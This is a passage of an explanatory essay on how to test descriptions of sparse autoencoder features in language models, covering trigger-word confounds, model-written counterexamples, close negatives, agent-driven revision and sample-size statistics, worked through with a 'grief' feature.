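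The large effects are harder to dismiss. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, inserting tokens produced an average d of 1.47, compared with 0.89 for real mathematical reasoning, though taking the best of eight methods favours the insertions somewhat. Even in the layer of Gemma 3 12B with the fewest token-driven features, the insertions raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only about a third of the way to its level on reasoning text, so a minority of strong responses probably accounts for much of the increase in the average.

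Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to suspect trigger words. Suppose the activations on reasoning text are

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction for a recurring word and g is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. An SAE's penalty on activity, of size λ, in effect subtracts λ/2 from the size of each strength and sets anything smaller to zero. Take a = b = 1, a hundred directions for g and λ = 0.5. The word's strength falls from 1 to 0.75. The strengths in the other directions are typically around 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.25, so nearly all of them disappear and only about 0.2 per cent of their combined squared strength survives. Real SAE training is messier than this. Still, if a concept usually comes with a fixed phrase, the phrase is the first rival a tester should try to rule out.

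### Counterexamples written on request

For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. It received the feature's strongest tokens and several activating passages, and proposed a hypothesis about the pattern behind them. It then wrote five texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of activating passages that were supposed to keep the reasoning and lose the pattern.

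A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum. The process stopped once there were three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

One feature was active on passages that split a calculation into steps, but it also responded strongly to "To iron the dress shirts correctly, I need to press the collars separately". Of the 248 features that went through this procedure in the main experiments, Gemini classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

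Ma and colleagues call their definition "intentionally strict", and a threshold of three counterexamples is indeed strict. A feature that wrongly stays inactive on only 10 per cent of paraphrases would still produce at least three counterexamples 89 per cent of the time over ten rounds and 50 paraphrases. It would produce that many within the first two rounds only 7 per cent of the time. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 75 per cent had met the stopping rule by the second round, so most of the features must have been wrong far more than 10 per cent of the time.

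A more serious problem is that Gemini's labels determined what counted as reasoning. It labelled a text beginning "To critique this novel effectively, I need to formulate a structured approach" as non-reasoning, although many readers would call that planning. Some of the paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were meant to keep. In one activating passage, somebody describes thinking through recent developments in AI to answer a question. The paraphrase keeps only the claim that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature for deliberation should be inactive on it.

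Other counterexamples are more convincing, such as safety advice for hikers crossing a mountain pass, which activated a feature for planning phrases. The published examples are good evidence that "reasoning" is too generous a description of these features, and that something like "first-person planning language" would fit several of them better. But they don't justify accepting the result of zero out of 248 without further checks. Human raters who didn't know the activations could check the labels, and running the procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning would show how often a correct description passes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

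A revised description also needs new test texts. Gemini arrived at its final descriptions by studying the counterexamples, so those counterexamples can't confirm them.

### Close negatives

Two of the same researchers had earlier co-written *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025), which uses similarity to find close negative sentences (texts that shouldn't activate the feature) instead of unrelated ones. The paper reports that close negatives refute descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, which tend to produce descriptions that are too broad.

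The choice of non-activating snippets can greatly change a description's score. In an invented example, a feature responds only to funeral words, but its description is "grief". A judge with that description accepts 90 per cent of the activating snippets and rejects 98 per cent of random ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.94. If the random snippets are replaced with passages about people grieving over a divorce, on which the feature is inactive, the judge rejects only 30 per cent of them, and the score for the same feature and description falls to 0.60.

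If the tester selects negatives because the feature is inactive on them, the test can show that a description is too broad but not that the feature has a second trigger. To find a second trigger, the tester has to choose or write hard negatives before looking at the activations, and then see which of them activate the feature.

### An agent that writes its own test suite

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automated the whole cycle of testing and revision with a system called InterpAgent. A language model starts from an ordinary description and writes 24 prompts, including some that should activate the feature, some that shouldn't, edge cases and adversarial cases. The system runs the prompts through the subject model, and the language model revises the description based on the failures. After up to four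 revisions, the system ranks all the versions using seven measures.

The tests can reveal mistakes in descriptions. One feature was described as being about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting. The description had a detection score of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompts that should have activated the feature did so no more than the controls (Cohen's d of 0). The description had left out that the text was in informal French. A revised description that included this reached a d of 2.53.

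Another revision of the description, with almost the same wording, had a d of −0.72. Results like this are unsurprising with only about a dozen prompts on each side. If the true hit rate is 80 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on 12 prompts is roughly 23 points.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description scored highest for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the original usually competed with four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a revision would win 80 per cent of the time, so these win rates aren't evidence that revision helps. A fairer test would compare the original with one revision chosen before the final scoring.

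By default, the same model writes the descriptions, prompts and criticism and also acts as the judge, which brings back some of the circularity. The activations still come from the subject model, so a description that omits French can fail no matter where the prompts came from. But if the model that writes the prompts equates grief with bereavement, its adversarial prompts might include a comic funeral and the phrase "good grief" but no divorce, and its criticism would have the same gap. More rounds with the same model are unlikely to fill it.

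The system's best independent check compares the results of its statistical search with neurons that other researchers had already identified by hand, so it doesn't depend on the model's assessment of a description. In a small network trained on Python code, the search found two of four such neurons.

### Separating the writer from the judge

Researchers who test hiring software face the same problem when a language model writes the CVs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends using one model family to write CVs and another to score them whenever a language model does the ranking. Otherwise, the paper argues, an apparent bias might come from the writing model's habits or from the scoring model's preference for its own style.

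In the CV tests, the writer first produces a neutral CV and then adds one personal characteristic, keeping the qualifications the same. An interpretability researcher can do the same with a story by writing a scene and then changing only whether a character has died.

Two families can still share associations, so giving the second writer different information should help more, particularly if it never sees the description.

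### A test for the grief feature

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that the GPT-2 small feature from Neuronpedia represents grief. The published snippets include "mourning dove" and "Good grief", which suggest a rival description, "words connected with mourning". The test below would distinguish between the two descriptions.

Each passage has 60 tokens, and any activation counts as a hit. The feature is active on 0.027 per cent of tokens, so a random passage of this length would be a hit at most 1.6 per cent of the time.

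| 100 passages of each kind | Writer | Hits if "grief" is right | Hits if "mourning words" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages about grief | Model A, given the description | Many | Many |
| Losses, with no mourning words | Model B, given only a situation | Many | Few |
| Mourning words, with no grief | Both models, half each | Few | Many |
| The same situations with no loss | Model B | Few | Few |
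| Natural text about grief, with no mourning words | People | Many | Few |
| Passages for another description, such as "school reunions" | Model A | Few | Few |

Models A and B come from different families. People write the 100 situations for model B, half of them about deaths and half about the loss of a marriage, a career or a country. One might be "a man lays the table for two, as he did every evening until March". In the version with no loss, the man's wife is on her way home. The researcher compiles a list of mourning words from the feature's activating snippets, and software rejects any passage that contains one of them.

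The hard negatives in the third row might describe a mourning dove, or an undertaker applying for a parking permit. The writers produce them before anyone looks at the activations.

For the natural text, the researcher collects letters, memoirs and forum posts by source, because a keyword search for "grief" would mostly find passages with mourning words. Three people who don't know the activations then decide whether anybody in each passage is grieving. They should also label 100 passages that did activate the feature, mixed in with the others, because the table can't show what else activates it. For example, if one passage in a thousand is about grief, and the feature is active on 80 per cent of those passages and 1 per cent of all others, only about 7 per cent of the passages that activate it will be about grief.

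The last row is a shuffled description, which checks whether the feature responds to model A's stories in general. Controls like this sometimes trigger warnings. In Yashwant and colleagues' hiring audit, one of the borderline warnings was about the neutral baseline.

If the researcher adds a judge who uses the description to predict activations, there should be a condition with no description as well. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains why, using a judge that answers questions with the help of explanations of a model's activations. The gap between a matched explanation and a mismatched one has two parts:

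matched − mismatched = (matched − none) + (none − mismatched)

If a judge scores 0.80 with the right description, 0.60 with none and 0.30 with a wrong one, the gap between the right and wrong descriptions is 0.50. The right description raises the score by only 0.20, and the wrong one lowers it by the other 0.30.

### What would refute the description

The researcher should write down the pass marks before running the test. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable:

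- "Grief" survives if the second and fifth rows each have at least 70 hits and the third has no more than 20.
- "Grief" fails if either the second or the fifth row has fewer than 50 hits, or if the third has more than 50.
- Any other result calls for a more precise description and a new set of passages.

Without such a rule, researchers could easily explain away a bad result by saying the passages were too subtle. A split within the second row would also be informative. If 45 of the 50 passages about deaths were hits but only 5 of the 50 about other losses were, the total of 50 would be just high enough to avoid outright failure, but "bereavement" would be the obvious description to test next.

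### How many passages are enough?

For a hit rate p measured on n independent passages, the 95 per cent margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 80 hits in 100 passages, this gives 0.078, so the true rate is probably between 72 and 88 per cent.

Comparing two conditions is less precise than measuring one because both rates are uncertain. With 100 passages in each condition and one rate at 80 per cent, the observed gap has to be about 12 points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The true gap has to be about 18 points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

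| True hit rates in the two conditions | Passages needed in each for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

A hundred passages are therefore more than enough to choose between "grief" and "mourning words", where the predicted gaps are 50 points or more, but too few to show that one explainer's description is slightly better than another's.

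Matching the passages can reduce the margin of error. Suppose models A and B write about the same 100 situations, with 80 hits for A and 68 for B. If the researcher treats the two sets as unrelated, the 12-point gap has a margin of 12 points. But if 18 situations are hits only in A's version and 6 only in B's, the matched comparison has a margin of about 9 points, so the difference is significant.

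Repeating situations widens the margin of error. If the researcher asks for ten passages about each of ten situations, the passages about one situation will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between passages about the same situation is 0.3, the 100 passages give only about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the margin of error on an 80 per cent success rate grows from 8 points to 15. These margins don't account for mistakes that both writers share.

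### Controls for a catalogue and controls for a claim

The full design takes too much labor to run on every feature. Each rater might have to rate 200 passages to find 100 suitable grief passages, plus the 100 that activated the feature. If each passage takes 30 seconds, three raters would spend a combined seven and a half hours on one feature, or nearly four working years on a thousand.

Model-written descriptions and tests cost far less. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured about $6 per thousand features for their full cycle with GPT-4o mini. They project $124 per thousand with GPT-5.4, but their projection for GPT-4o mini is less than a third of the measured cost.

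Inserting trigger words is also practical for a large catalogue of features, because it needs no test writer. Ma and colleagues selected and tested 100 features this way in about an hour on one GPU, whereas their search for counterexamples took about two hours for up to 20 features. Intruder tests need no description, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* includes a run on 1,800 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

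Testing shuffled descriptions takes almost no extra work if the test sentences for all the features already exist, because the researcher can run each sentence through the subject model once and record every feature's activation. Sentences written for "closing brackets" serve as easy controls for "grief", and sentences written for "funerals" or "loneliness" serve as harder ones. The same run should include a random baseline, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones.

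Ten passages per feature would be enough to judge a catalogue as a whole. Over a thousand features, the average hit rate would have a margin of error of at most about 3 points, but a single feature with a hit rate of 80 per cent would have a margin of about 25 points. This could produce the stable averages and unstable rankings that van der Ben and colleagues found.

The second writer, the situations and the human labels are worth the effort for the few features on which a paper's claim depends. A researcher could also use all three to test a random sample of descriptions from the catalogue. If 10 of 50 failed, the failure rate for the whole catalogue would be about 20 per cent, give or take 11 points.
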